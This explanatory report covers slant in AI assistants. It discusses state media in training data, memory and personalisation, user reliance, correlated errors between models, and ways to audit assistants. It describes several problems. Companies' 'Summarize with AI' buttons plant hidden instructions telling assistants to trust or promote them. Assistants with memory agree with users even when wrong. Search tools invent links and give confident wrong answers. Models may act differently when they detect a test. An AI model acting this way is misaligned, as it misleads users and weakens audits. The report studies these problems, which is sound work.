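A government can also influence assistants that it doesn't regulate, because their makers train them on text from the web. Newspapers increasingly restrict access to their articles, while governments publish theirs for free. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. That was 1.64% of the total, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who filtered out those sites would miss most of this material.

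The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by giving extra training to Llama 2, a small model whose inner workings are public. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. With enough scripted articles, the model's answer to whether China is an autocracy changed from yes to no.

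Only the big companies can repeat that experiment on their own models, so the researchers compared answers in different languages. Nine people judged pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and saw no such difference on questions that weren't about China. Across 37 other countries, where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language.

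The Llama experiment shows a cause, but in a small model previously trained on little Chinese text, and the evidence from commercial models shows only a pattern. Ordinary people who write in Chinese may also be more favourable to China's government than people who write in English. Answers in English aren't necessarily neutral either. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and they think the influence on models has so far been unintentional.

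The pattern has persisted as models have improved. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much more favourable the models were to its government in the local language than in English. The problem may be worst in languages with little text online, where there are fewer other pages to balance state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

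### Can anyone plant material for assistants to find?

Many companies are trying to slant assistants in their favour. Semafor's *Chatbots are learning from Reddit and LinkedIn* (2026) describes research by Semrush suggesting that a company's own social media posts influence how assistants describe it. Semrush works in AI marketing, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Some companies act less openly. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), Microsoft found 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained instructions telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. This shows that the companies intended to influence assistants, but not how often they succeeded.

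The work on state media somewhat supports the idea that planting works at scale. A determined organisation could easily produce as many articles as the 6,400 that changed Llama. Waight and colleagues also did a smaller study of official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, which suggested that public health bodies influence models too.

But Llama was given those articles all together at the end of its training, whereas a real campaign would have to compete with billions of other pages. The researchers expect influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a very large amount, repeats the same phrases and uses a language that few others write in. China's government easily meets the first two conditions, while a small firm writing in English about migraine tablets probably meets none.

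Such a firm might do better with retrieval, since a single page can be enough if the assistant finds it and little else covers the subject. But the gain may not last. A marketer who had filled Reddit with favourable comments would have lost most of the resulting ChatGPT citations within a week in August 2026.

### What counts as neutral?

The dispute over political slant is partly about where the middle is. xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions. The Decoder describes that version's answers to the Times's 41 questions as much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. But in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans of both parties saw a leftward slant in nearly every company's models. If those readers are the standard, an assistant can answer much as its competitors do and still lean left.

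Rankings of models also don't show how far any model is from a fair account. For example, when Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

Assistants could also be judged against the evidence, but an assistant can slant its answer by choosing what to count. When the Times asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok's May version didn't name either side. Its July version answered that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". In June, Grok had claimed that right-wing violence was deadlier, which several studies support. The July answer counts incidents and the June claim counts deaths, so they don't contradict each other. A fair answer would give both figures and say how good the data are, even if one party disliked the result.

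Equal treatment is complicated too. Under the instructions that Willison found, Grok 4 had to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but also assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The first instruction is meant to produce balance, but a model following the second would discount some sources before reading them.

### A different tilt for each user

In August 2025, CJR reports, Altman said that ChatGPT should start near the middle but become "super woke" or conservative for users who want that. Someone who picks a slant at least knows about it, but an assistant's memory can also create one that the user never asked for.

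In a study of 38 people by researchers at MIT and Penn State, models with a memory of their users were more likely to agree with them, even when the users were wrong. The models also reflected people's political views back at them. Another study examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. These memories included people's goals and beliefs as well as facts about them. No study has directly tested how personalisation changes the news that an assistant presents.

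Owners have little commercial reason to prevent this. A 2026 paper in *Science* found that people rated flattering, agreeable answers as better and were more willing to use the same models again.

Personal slant is also easy to miss from outside. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour use the same assistant. She has told it that she distrusts drug companies, and he has told it that doctors usually know best. When they ask about the same tablets, it tells her mostly about the patients who stopped taking them and tells him mostly about those who did well. Anyone who averaged the two answers would conclude that the assistant was balanced.

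## Does reliance leave people less independent, or only better informed?

Relying on an assistant can make people both better informed and less independent. Experiments show that people learn about as much from an assistant as from a search engine, but provide much less evidence about whether those people could tell if the assistant began to mislead them.

### What people gain

The best evidence of a benefit comes from the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues, in which assistants and search engines improved people's political knowledge about equally. The trials had 2,858 participants, and according to AISI the topics included immigration, climate change, vaccines and criminal justice reform.

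Assistants can also weaken people's false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot answered their reasons with counterevidence. Their belief fell by 22%, and the change lasted. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without counterevidence, the effect disappeared. This looks more like learning than deference to a machine, though the participants still relied on the chatbot alone for the facts.

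Searching for oneself can also mislead. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on people who searched online to judge news stories. Searching made them 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true. If 30 in 100 people would have believed the story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. People with weak digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results. An assistant can therefore leave people better informed if it is more reliable than an ordinary person's own searches, even if it is less reliable than an ideal researcher.

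### A narrower range of claims

An accurate answer can still leave out most of what other sources say. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety people lose this way. They tested 27 models on 155 subjects, including democracy, K-pop and historical events in 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each subject. The researchers used software to break the answers into 70 million claims and group those that meant the same thing.

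They then calculated each model's Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat:

Diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of a model's claims that fall into group i. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If one claim takes up 70% of its output and the other three take up 10% each, it scores about 2.6, because a reader will mostly see the same claim. The researchers also trimmed the models' samples so that each gave an equally complete picture of its model's claims.

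For comparison, the researchers extracted the claims from up to 40 of Google's top results on each subject. These pages scored 3,110 for variety on average, 19% more than GPT-5, the most varied model, which scored 2,621. Most models scored much lower. The average was about 940 when models answered from memory and about 1,600 when they used retrieval, so retrieval closed only about 30% of the gap with the search results. Large models scored lower than small ones, possibly because they memorise more.

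The models' answers also reflected some people's knowledge more than others'. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues examined, the models' English answers matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one. A Brazilian who asks in English about a Brazilian politician may get mostly what English speakers have written about that person.

These scores don't describe what one person reads, because hardly anyone reads 200 answers or 40 web pages to learn about one subject. Someone who opens only the first search result may see fewer claims than someone who reads an assistant's three paragraphs. The scores also rise with variety of any kind, so a forum full of rumours would raise a search engine's score. Most model families gave more varied answers over the three years studied. If that continued after GPT-5, newer models may have caught up with search.

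The pooled comparison is more informative about a whole population. If Ruth and her neighbour have read different things about their tablets, one may be able to correct the other. They lose that chance if everyone they know gets the same few claims.

### People's own questions

Users also narrow what they see through what they ask for. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched a disputed policy, such as universal health care, using either a search engine or an assistant built on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents, and participants weren't allowed to use anything else.

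The researchers sorted participants' queries by whether they favoured the person's existing view. Among search engine users, the share of queries favouring that view was only 1.5 percentage points higher than the share opposing it. Among assistant users, the difference was 15 points, or 16 if the assistant also gave references. People typed about three and a half queries each, so this amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people.

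Some of that difference may only reflect phrasing, since full sentences express an opinion more often than search keywords do. The people using the search engine could also be selective later, when they chose what to open. On average they clicked on 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. People using the assistant spent 117 seconds reading answers that supported their view and 79 seconds reading answers that opposed it. Supportive material therefore got about 58% of the clicks and 60% of the reading time, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

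The two groups' opinions and essays didn't differ significantly afterwards. But when everyone read two new articles, one on each side, people who had used the assistant more strongly favoured the article that matched their existing view.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the assistant towards or against the user's view. When it supported the user's view, the difference between supportive and opposing questions was 43 points, compared with 16 for a neutral assistant. Yet people didn't rate the supportive assistant as reliably more biased than the neutral one. An assistant slanted against the user's view made people's essays more balanced but barely changed what they asked. These results are a reason to worry about assistants that remember their users' politics, because a slant towards users' views could lead them to ask more questions that reinforce it.

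### Who checks, and what they find

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use, because people could look for answers anywhere. The researchers asked 199 people six tricky questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

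Of the 199 people, 82 visited a site other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. Checking depended mostly on the person, and especially on how much they trusted chatbots in general. People were no more likely to visit such a site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

This matters for independence because checking is most valuable at the right moment. Visiting more sites didn't make people more accurate either. That result may not apply to easier questions, since the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, many websites say elephants were the first to pass the mirror test, but dolphins passed it earlier. Participants also could earn only ten pence per question, and someone in Ruth's position would have a much better reason to keep looking.

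Half the participants got a warm chatbot that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Its warmth about doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It also increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues treat warmth as a hidden cause of overreliance, but it may simply make people more inclined to agree. It had no reliable effect on how many questions participants got right.

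A person who decides to check also needs a citation that leads to the right place. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test of this by Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that were easy to trace, with the original article among the first three Google results.

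When the tools couldn't find the article, they often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of reporting that they couldn't find it. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Several tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

If a link is invented, Ruth at least finds out when she clicks on it. A link to a real but irrelevant page can waste her evening, and one that credits the wrong publisher can lead her to trust or distrust the wrong people. But the test is more than a year old, and people rarely ask an assistant to identify an article from an excerpt. It shows how a bad citation can keep readers from checking an answer, but it doesn't measure how often today's assistants give one.

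People don't read most of the correct citations either. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with an assistant's help and had to cite at least four sources. The experiment compared four ways of displaying those sources. In one, moving the cursor over a citation showed the source's title, website and a short extract. People who saw this version included an average of 5.4 citations but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they evidently cited most pages based on the preview alone.

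### Does the ability to check fade?

Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed some of them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3% since the start.

This suggests that the chatbot had weakened participants' judgement, but their scores on items they judged alone before talking to it didn't change significantly over the month. A lost skill should have lowered both sets of scores. Participants may instead have been tired by the end of a session, or may have stopped trying hard after the chatbot had been doing the work. All of them used the chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have done after a month of practising without it.

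Before the experiment, the researchers also removed the six items the chatbot had misjudged, leaving 49 that it had got right. Participants therefore had good reason to trust it and little chance to practise catching its mistakes.

No study seems to have followed regular users for longer than a month while testing how well they judge claims without an assistant. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that a loss of skill could take years to appear. They add that AI changes so quickly that a long study's results might no longer apply by the time it ended.

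### Why both sides can be right

Suppose Ruth accepts everything her assistant tells her, while her neighbour checks every answer and corrects half the mistakes. If the assistant is right 98 times in 100, Ruth ends up with 98 correct answers and her neighbour with 99. Their scores on a knowledge test would hardly differ. If a change in the assistant's sources then cuts its accuracy to 70%, Ruth gets 70 right and her neighbour gets 85.

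Aslett's experiments suggest that checking can also make people abandon right answers. If checking made the neighbour give up one right answer in 50, he would get 97 right while the assistant was working well, slightly fewer than Ruth. He would still get about 84 right after the assistant deteriorated. So checking could make him look worse informed while the assistant works well, even though it protects him if the assistant fails.

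According to Yazan and colleagues, a study by Si and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, its users did worse. The trials by Luettgau and colleagues likewise show that assistants inform people well when they work well, but they don't show what would happen to the same people if an assistant became unreliable.

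Some researchers whose experiments found benefits are also worried. Costello and Hannah Kirk, who helped lead the British trials, co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which warns that handing mental work to AI could cause cognitive decline, and that people and AI systems learning from each other could narrow what both draw on. The paper also argues that AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default.

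A defender of assistants could reply that people reasonably stop checking things that rarely fail, just as few people add up a supermarket receipt by hand. But a shopper who suspects an error can still do the sum, and the shop can't stop other customers from finding the same error. Ruth can't work out the risk to her liver by reasoning alone, so her safety depends on whether she or someone else can still reach independent evidence.

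### Asking a second assistant

The easiest way for Ruth to check an answer is to ask another assistant the same question. Yazan and colleagues recommend this because people who tended to consult other AI tools answered more questions correctly. But individuals did no better on the questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. People who like to compare AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

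A second assistant is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, but even accurate models from different companies tended to share errors. One Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though nobody has publicly reported a connection between them. If this pattern holds, choosing two accurate assistants from rival companies won't guarantee Ruth two independent opinions.

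To see how shared errors affect her, suppose she asks two assistants 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Each assistant gets 800 right. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on 40 questions and give the same wrong answer to about 13 of those. If the second assistant instead fails on half the questions the first gets wrong, they are both wrong on 100 and, at the 60% rate of agreement, give the same wrong answer to 60.

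| Out of 1,000 questions | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
| One right and one wrong | 320 | 200 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 8% |

One assistant alone is wrong 20% of the time. Asking a second still helps, because when the two agree, they are less likely to be wrong than one alone. But an answer that both give is about four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were unrelated. The assistants also agree more often, on 760 questions instead of 653, so Ruth would feel reassured more often even though their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

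Asking more assistants doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 picked the same wrong answer out of nine. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same on legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

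However, on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right. Ruth may therefore learn more from disagreement than from a vote. If two assistants contradict each other about her tablets, at least one is wrong, and she knows to ask a pharmacist. She can't keep adding assistants until one disagrees, because a weak model will also disagree with right answers.

These studies used exam questions, where every answer is right or wrong. A second assistant could be more useful for revealing slant towards the company that owns the first. If a Google model and an Amazon model each favour their own company's services, they will tend to recommend different ones, and a user who asks both will see that there is a choice. But if both assistants leave out a warning because neither found the document that contains it, asking both won't reveal the omission.

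### Designs that make checking easier

He and Liu's experiment shows that displaying sources more prominently doesn't always help. One group saw sources in a sidebar, lined up with the citations in the answer, while another had to open a collapsed list. When the assistant gave few citations, the sidebar group's essays scored lower than the other group's on combining sources. The gap narrowed as citations increased, and the sidebar group scored higher beyond about 22 citations. An AI model graded the essays, so people might judge them differently. None of the four designs tested had a detectable effect on how much people trusted the assistant.

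Marchal and colleagues want assistants to do more than show their sources. The researchers work at Google, which owns a gateway, but several of their proposals would make a gateway easier to challenge. They propose that an assistant explain, on request, how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its evidence and how much weight it gave to conflicting findings. It should also state what would make the conclusion false.

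That last requirement could help Ruth most. Suppose the assistant said that her tablets were safe for long-term use unless follow-up studies had found liver damage after the original trials ended. She would then know what to ask the pharmacist, even if she had never thought about her liver. But the explanation would come from the assistant, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. They also cite evidence that detailed explanations can make people trust a system too much.

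Another suggestion is to use visual markers, so that a statement based on scientific consensus would look different from one based on a few blogs. Readers could use the markers to decide where to spend their time. But if the assistant's owner controls the markers, a slanted assistant could put the strongest one on a claim that doesn't deserve it.

A digitally signed record of who produced a document and how others changed it would be more independent evidence. It might show that the health site Ruth consulted had reworded the same press release that her assistant found. A signature can confirm where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. Because such a record could also expose people's identities or help someone monitor them, Marchal and colleagues call for privacy protections.

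Other proposals aim to preserve people's skills. An assistant could ask what a user thinks of a draft's structure before offering to write the essay. Marchal and colleagues admit that users may find such prompts unhelpful or pedantic. Most people choose assistants for speed, so a company that added these prompts to every answer could lose users to one that didn't. Making the prompts opt-in would avoid that, but people who never check the assistant's answers would probably leave them off.

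The most ambitious idea is to create "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them as a reference for both people and AI. If AI companies were the only ones using them, assistants might become more accurate, but Ruth would still have to take the assistants' word for what the collections contained. She could check independently only if she could search the collections herself.

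## How can outsiders test an assistant for slant?

Outsiders can test an assistant for slant by asking it many matched questions and comparing the answers. Such an audit can reveal a slant that no single user would notice, but it reveals much less about the cause. The auditors also have to decide for themselves what an unslanted answer would look like.

The method comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed audits to find out whether landlords discriminated by race. Other researchers have since sent employers pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha. An employer can always give some reason for rejecting one applicant, but a gap across hundreds of matched pairs is hard to explain by anything other than the name. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed similar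 audits of online services and described five ways to do them.

### Five designs

One way to test a system for slant is to inspect its code. After the SABRE affair, rules forced airlines to disclose their ranking criteria, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work for modern systems. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did. Language models are even harder to inspect, because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. But an assistant's instructions are in ordinary English and can contain a line openly ordering discrimination, which Sandvig and colleagues assumed no company's code would contain. Grok's instructions, for example, stopped it from repeating a criticism of Musk and Trump.

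Auditors can also ask people what an assistant has told them, or collect their conversations with permission. But memory is unreliable, and Sandvig and colleagues cite surveys in which up to half of people's reports didn't match their measured behaviour. A browser extension, like the one that recorded Amazon searches, avoids this problem and captures the questions people really ask. But if Republicans and Democrats get different answers, they may have asked different questions. And Ruth may not want to share her conversations about her health, where slant could do a lot of harm.

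In a scraping audit, a script sends a series of questions and saves the replies, much as The Markup did with Amazon's search page. With assistants, the script usually goes through the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to query the model. This is cheap enough for thousands of questions, but ordinary users don't reach the assistant through that interface.

Auditors can also use programs that pose as users through false accounts. Two accounts might express opposite views of drug companies, then ask about the same tablets. Because the auditors control what each account has said, they can test whether its history changed the answer. Companies' terms of service often forbid false accounts, and Sandvig and colleagues worried that enough false data might disturb the system under study.

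They thought the most promising design was to recruit people, paid or unpaid, to ask set questions and send in the results. This tests the product the public uses, including the effects of each person's history. It costs more than a script, so auditors might use a script to look for slant and recruited users to check whether the public gets it too.

### A paired-prompt audit, step by step

Suppose an assistant's owner also runs a pharmacy that sells its own brand of Ruth's migraine medicine. Auditors want to know whether the assistant favours that brand over a competitor's with the same drug at the same dose. They could proceed like this:

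1. They collect several hundred questions that patients ask, and fix the list before seeing any answers. Otherwise they might pick the questions that make the company look worst.
2. They write two versions of each question, identical except for the brand name. The evidence about both brands is the same, so the answers should be too.
3. They ask each version several times, always in a new conversation, and mix the two versions in random order.
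4. They repeat the exercise from new accounts, accounts with a long history, and different countries.
5. Somebody replaces both brand names with "Brand X" and shuffles the answers. People who don't know which brand an answer was about then judge whether it would encourage a patient to buy, and tick off the warnings it contains from a list agreed in advance.
6. The auditors match the answers to their versions again and compare the scores.

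The tests that found Claude favouring Anthropic worked in a similar way, by changing only a company's name.

Testers need the list of warnings to catch omissions that a comparison alone would miss. If the assistant never mentions liver damage for either brand, the two versions will match, and the assistant would pass a test that only compared them.

Two brands of the same drug are also an unusually easy case to test. Political positions have no exact mirror image, and the evidence may favour one side, in which case a good assistant should treat the two requests differently. Auditors then need a standard for what each answer should contain, and the two sides may not agree on one.

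### How many answers are enough?

Sandvig and colleagues asked how little data an auditor would need to detect a significant bias. For two versions of a question, ordinary statistics gives an answer. Suppose that in the long run 50% of the answers about the competitor's brand would encourage a patient to buy, and 55% of those about the owner's. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of answers they need for each version is:

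n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With shares of 55% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per version.

| Encouraging answers, owner's brand vs. competitor's | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 70% vs. 50% | 90 |
| 60% vs. 50% | 384 |
| 55% vs. 50% | 1,560 |
| 51% vs. 50% | 39,200 |

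A tilt of only five points would mean that, if a million people asked about the owner's brand, 50,000 more of them would get an encouraging answer than if they had asked about the competitor's.

The 1,560 answers must be independent, but answers to the same question are correlated. If auditors ask each question m times and the correlation between its answers is ρ, they must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 repeats and a correlation of 0.3, they need about 10,450 answers per version, from 523 different questions. At that correlation, they need at least 468 questions no matter how many times they repeat each one.

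Those figures assume that the two versions use unrelated questions. Mirror-image pairs require fewer questions, because anything that makes a question draw encouraging answers about both brands cancels out when the pair is compared. Even so, a new question usually adds more information than another repeat of an old one.

Auditors who test 150 topics separately at the 5% significance level should expect seven or eight to look slanted by chance, even if none is. They should therefore set a stricter threshold or retest the suspicious topics with new questions.

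### What can spoil the comparison

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't help if a company changes its assistant partway through the test. If auditors asked about one brand on Monday and the other on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like slant. Alternating between the two brands throughout the test prevents this. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the 2014 paper, describes the content that auditors study as constantly changing and short-lived. An auditor therefore needs to save every answer with its date, and might ask a small fixed set of questions every day to find out when something changes.

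Because personalisation can hide a slant in the average, auditors should also report results separately for each kind of account.

The developer interface may lack the consumer app's instructions, memory and search tools. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that developers who build on Claude don't have to follow the company's standards for political answers and can set it up to reflect their own values. A test run through the developer interface therefore doesn't show whether the app is slanted.

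A model may behave differently when questions look like a test, and hundreds of tidy, symmetrical questions look unlike ordinary use. Companies could also train their models on questions that auditors have published. To guard against both problems, auditors can keep some questions secret and place them inside ordinary conversations. If a model does well on the public questions but badly on the secret ones, its public score is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

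### Counting sources, and the problem of the baseline

Some audits count the sources an assistant cites instead of scoring its answers. The auditor divides a publisher's share of the citations by its share of the sources available. A ratio above one suggests that the assistant favours that publisher, but the result depends on what counts as available. Suppose 40% of the pages that an assistant cites about Ruth's medicine come from the manufacturer:

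| What the auditor counts as available | Manufacturer's share of it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant page on the web | 10% | 4.0 |
| The pages that pharmacists consider the best evidence | 20% | 2.0 |
| A search engine's first 20 results | 40% | 1.0 |
| Relevant pages that the assistant is able to read | 50% | 0.8 |

The same citations can make the assistant look heavily slanted, fair, or even a little hard on the manufacturer, depending on the baseline. A search engine is a convenient baseline, but it may be slanted too. The last baseline is the fairest to the assistant, because an assistant can't cite a page it can't open. The pharmacists' baseline comes closest to what Ruth needs, though it is expensive and pharmacists may disagree.

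Websites can block AI assistants by accident. Hartholt (2026), in *Gemeenten blokkeren ChatGPT zonder dat zelf te weten* (roughly, "Municipalities block ChatGPT without knowing it"), reports that dozens of the 342 Dutch municipalities had unintentionally blocked assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. The usual cause was a security setting at the company that supplied the website. An auditor who found that an assistant rarely cited municipalities might blame the assistant when the websites were blocking it, but residents would miss the same information either way.

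A citation count also doesn't show what the assistant took from each page. It could cite the regulator and the manufacturer equally often and still repeat mostly what the manufacturer wrote.

### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

In October 2025, just before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of AI in the Netherlands, tested whether chatbots could give voters sound advice. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask people about 30 policy questions and find the party that agrees with them most.

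According to Firstpost, the authority used these voting aids to build profiles of imaginary voters, which it gave to the chatbots. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 and adds that the chatbots had to name the three best matches. The two counts conflict, since 200 profiles for each of the 15 parties in parliament would total 3,000, but either number would be enough to detect a large bias.

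*AP warns* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own press release, reports that the chatbots put one of just two parties first in more than 56% of cases: the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

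If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, a perfect voting aid would have put one of those two first only about 13% of the time. A set of profiles that mirrored the electorate would have raised that baseline, because the two parties were forecast to win the most seats. But missing an exact match is an error whichever baseline is used.

The chatbots drew voters on each side towards one big party and away from the centre. An audit that looked only for a tilt to the left or right could have missed this, because the two errors nearly balance. The right-wing PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

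Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model picks a party that seems a safe choice for the voter's political side, and often fails to distinguish similar parties. This may not fully explain the results, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the authority considered the bias clear but apparently not deliberate. The authority couldn't look inside the models to confirm van der Burgt's explanation or the lack of intent.

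The test is also limited because it treats the voting aids as correct, and those rely on someone's choice of 30 issues. Most people who ask a chatbot for voting advice probably don't give it their position on all 30. The authority also didn't measure how many people asked for advice or whether anyone changed their vote. Still, it had reason to urge companies to keep their chatbots from giving voting advice, since a voter could describe a party's programme perfectly without the chatbot ever naming that party. According to a 2026 reply to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the responsible government minister later discussed election safeguards with the companies, partly because of this audit.

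### Audits from the 2026 elections

The authority ran a second study for the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), an interior ministry briefing note, gave 12 March as the planned presentation date. An email company's blog post, Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, reports that the study covered five models, this time including Claude, and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a local party. That would be a serious omission, because parties that exist in only one town often win many votes in these elections. But these parties also leave much less text online for models to learn from, which could explain the omission even if the models have no preference for national parties.

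University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), published soon after that year's Danish election, describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, a candidate test from the news outlet Altinget. The models' positions were centrist or left of centre, and all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. But the questions came from the 2022 election, so the study is better evidence of the models' general leanings than of how they handled the issues of 2026. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

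Neither the Dutch nor the Danish work supports a simple claim about which side chatbots favour. In the Danish test, chatbots leaned towards the centre and left, but in the first Dutch test they neglected the centre and recommended the far right most. The two tests used different questions and definitions of a correct answer.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in the autumn of 2025. The timing was political as well as scientific, because the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

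For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 American topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that inflamed or dismissed the user's view, and unjustified refusals. The older model o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

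Emotional liberal questions made the models' answers less balanced than emotional conservative ones did. The difference could come from the models, or OpenAI may have written more provocative liberal questions. One of its liberal examples mentions children dying at the border, while the conservative counterpart mentions an invasion, and there is no scale for checking whether the two are equally provocative.

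Anthropic tested for slant using 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two requests in each pair got equally deep and helpful answers.

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly | Company's instructions included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
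| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably affect the results, so the table doesn't rank the products people use. GPT-5's 89% may not apply to ChatGPT, which has its own instructions.

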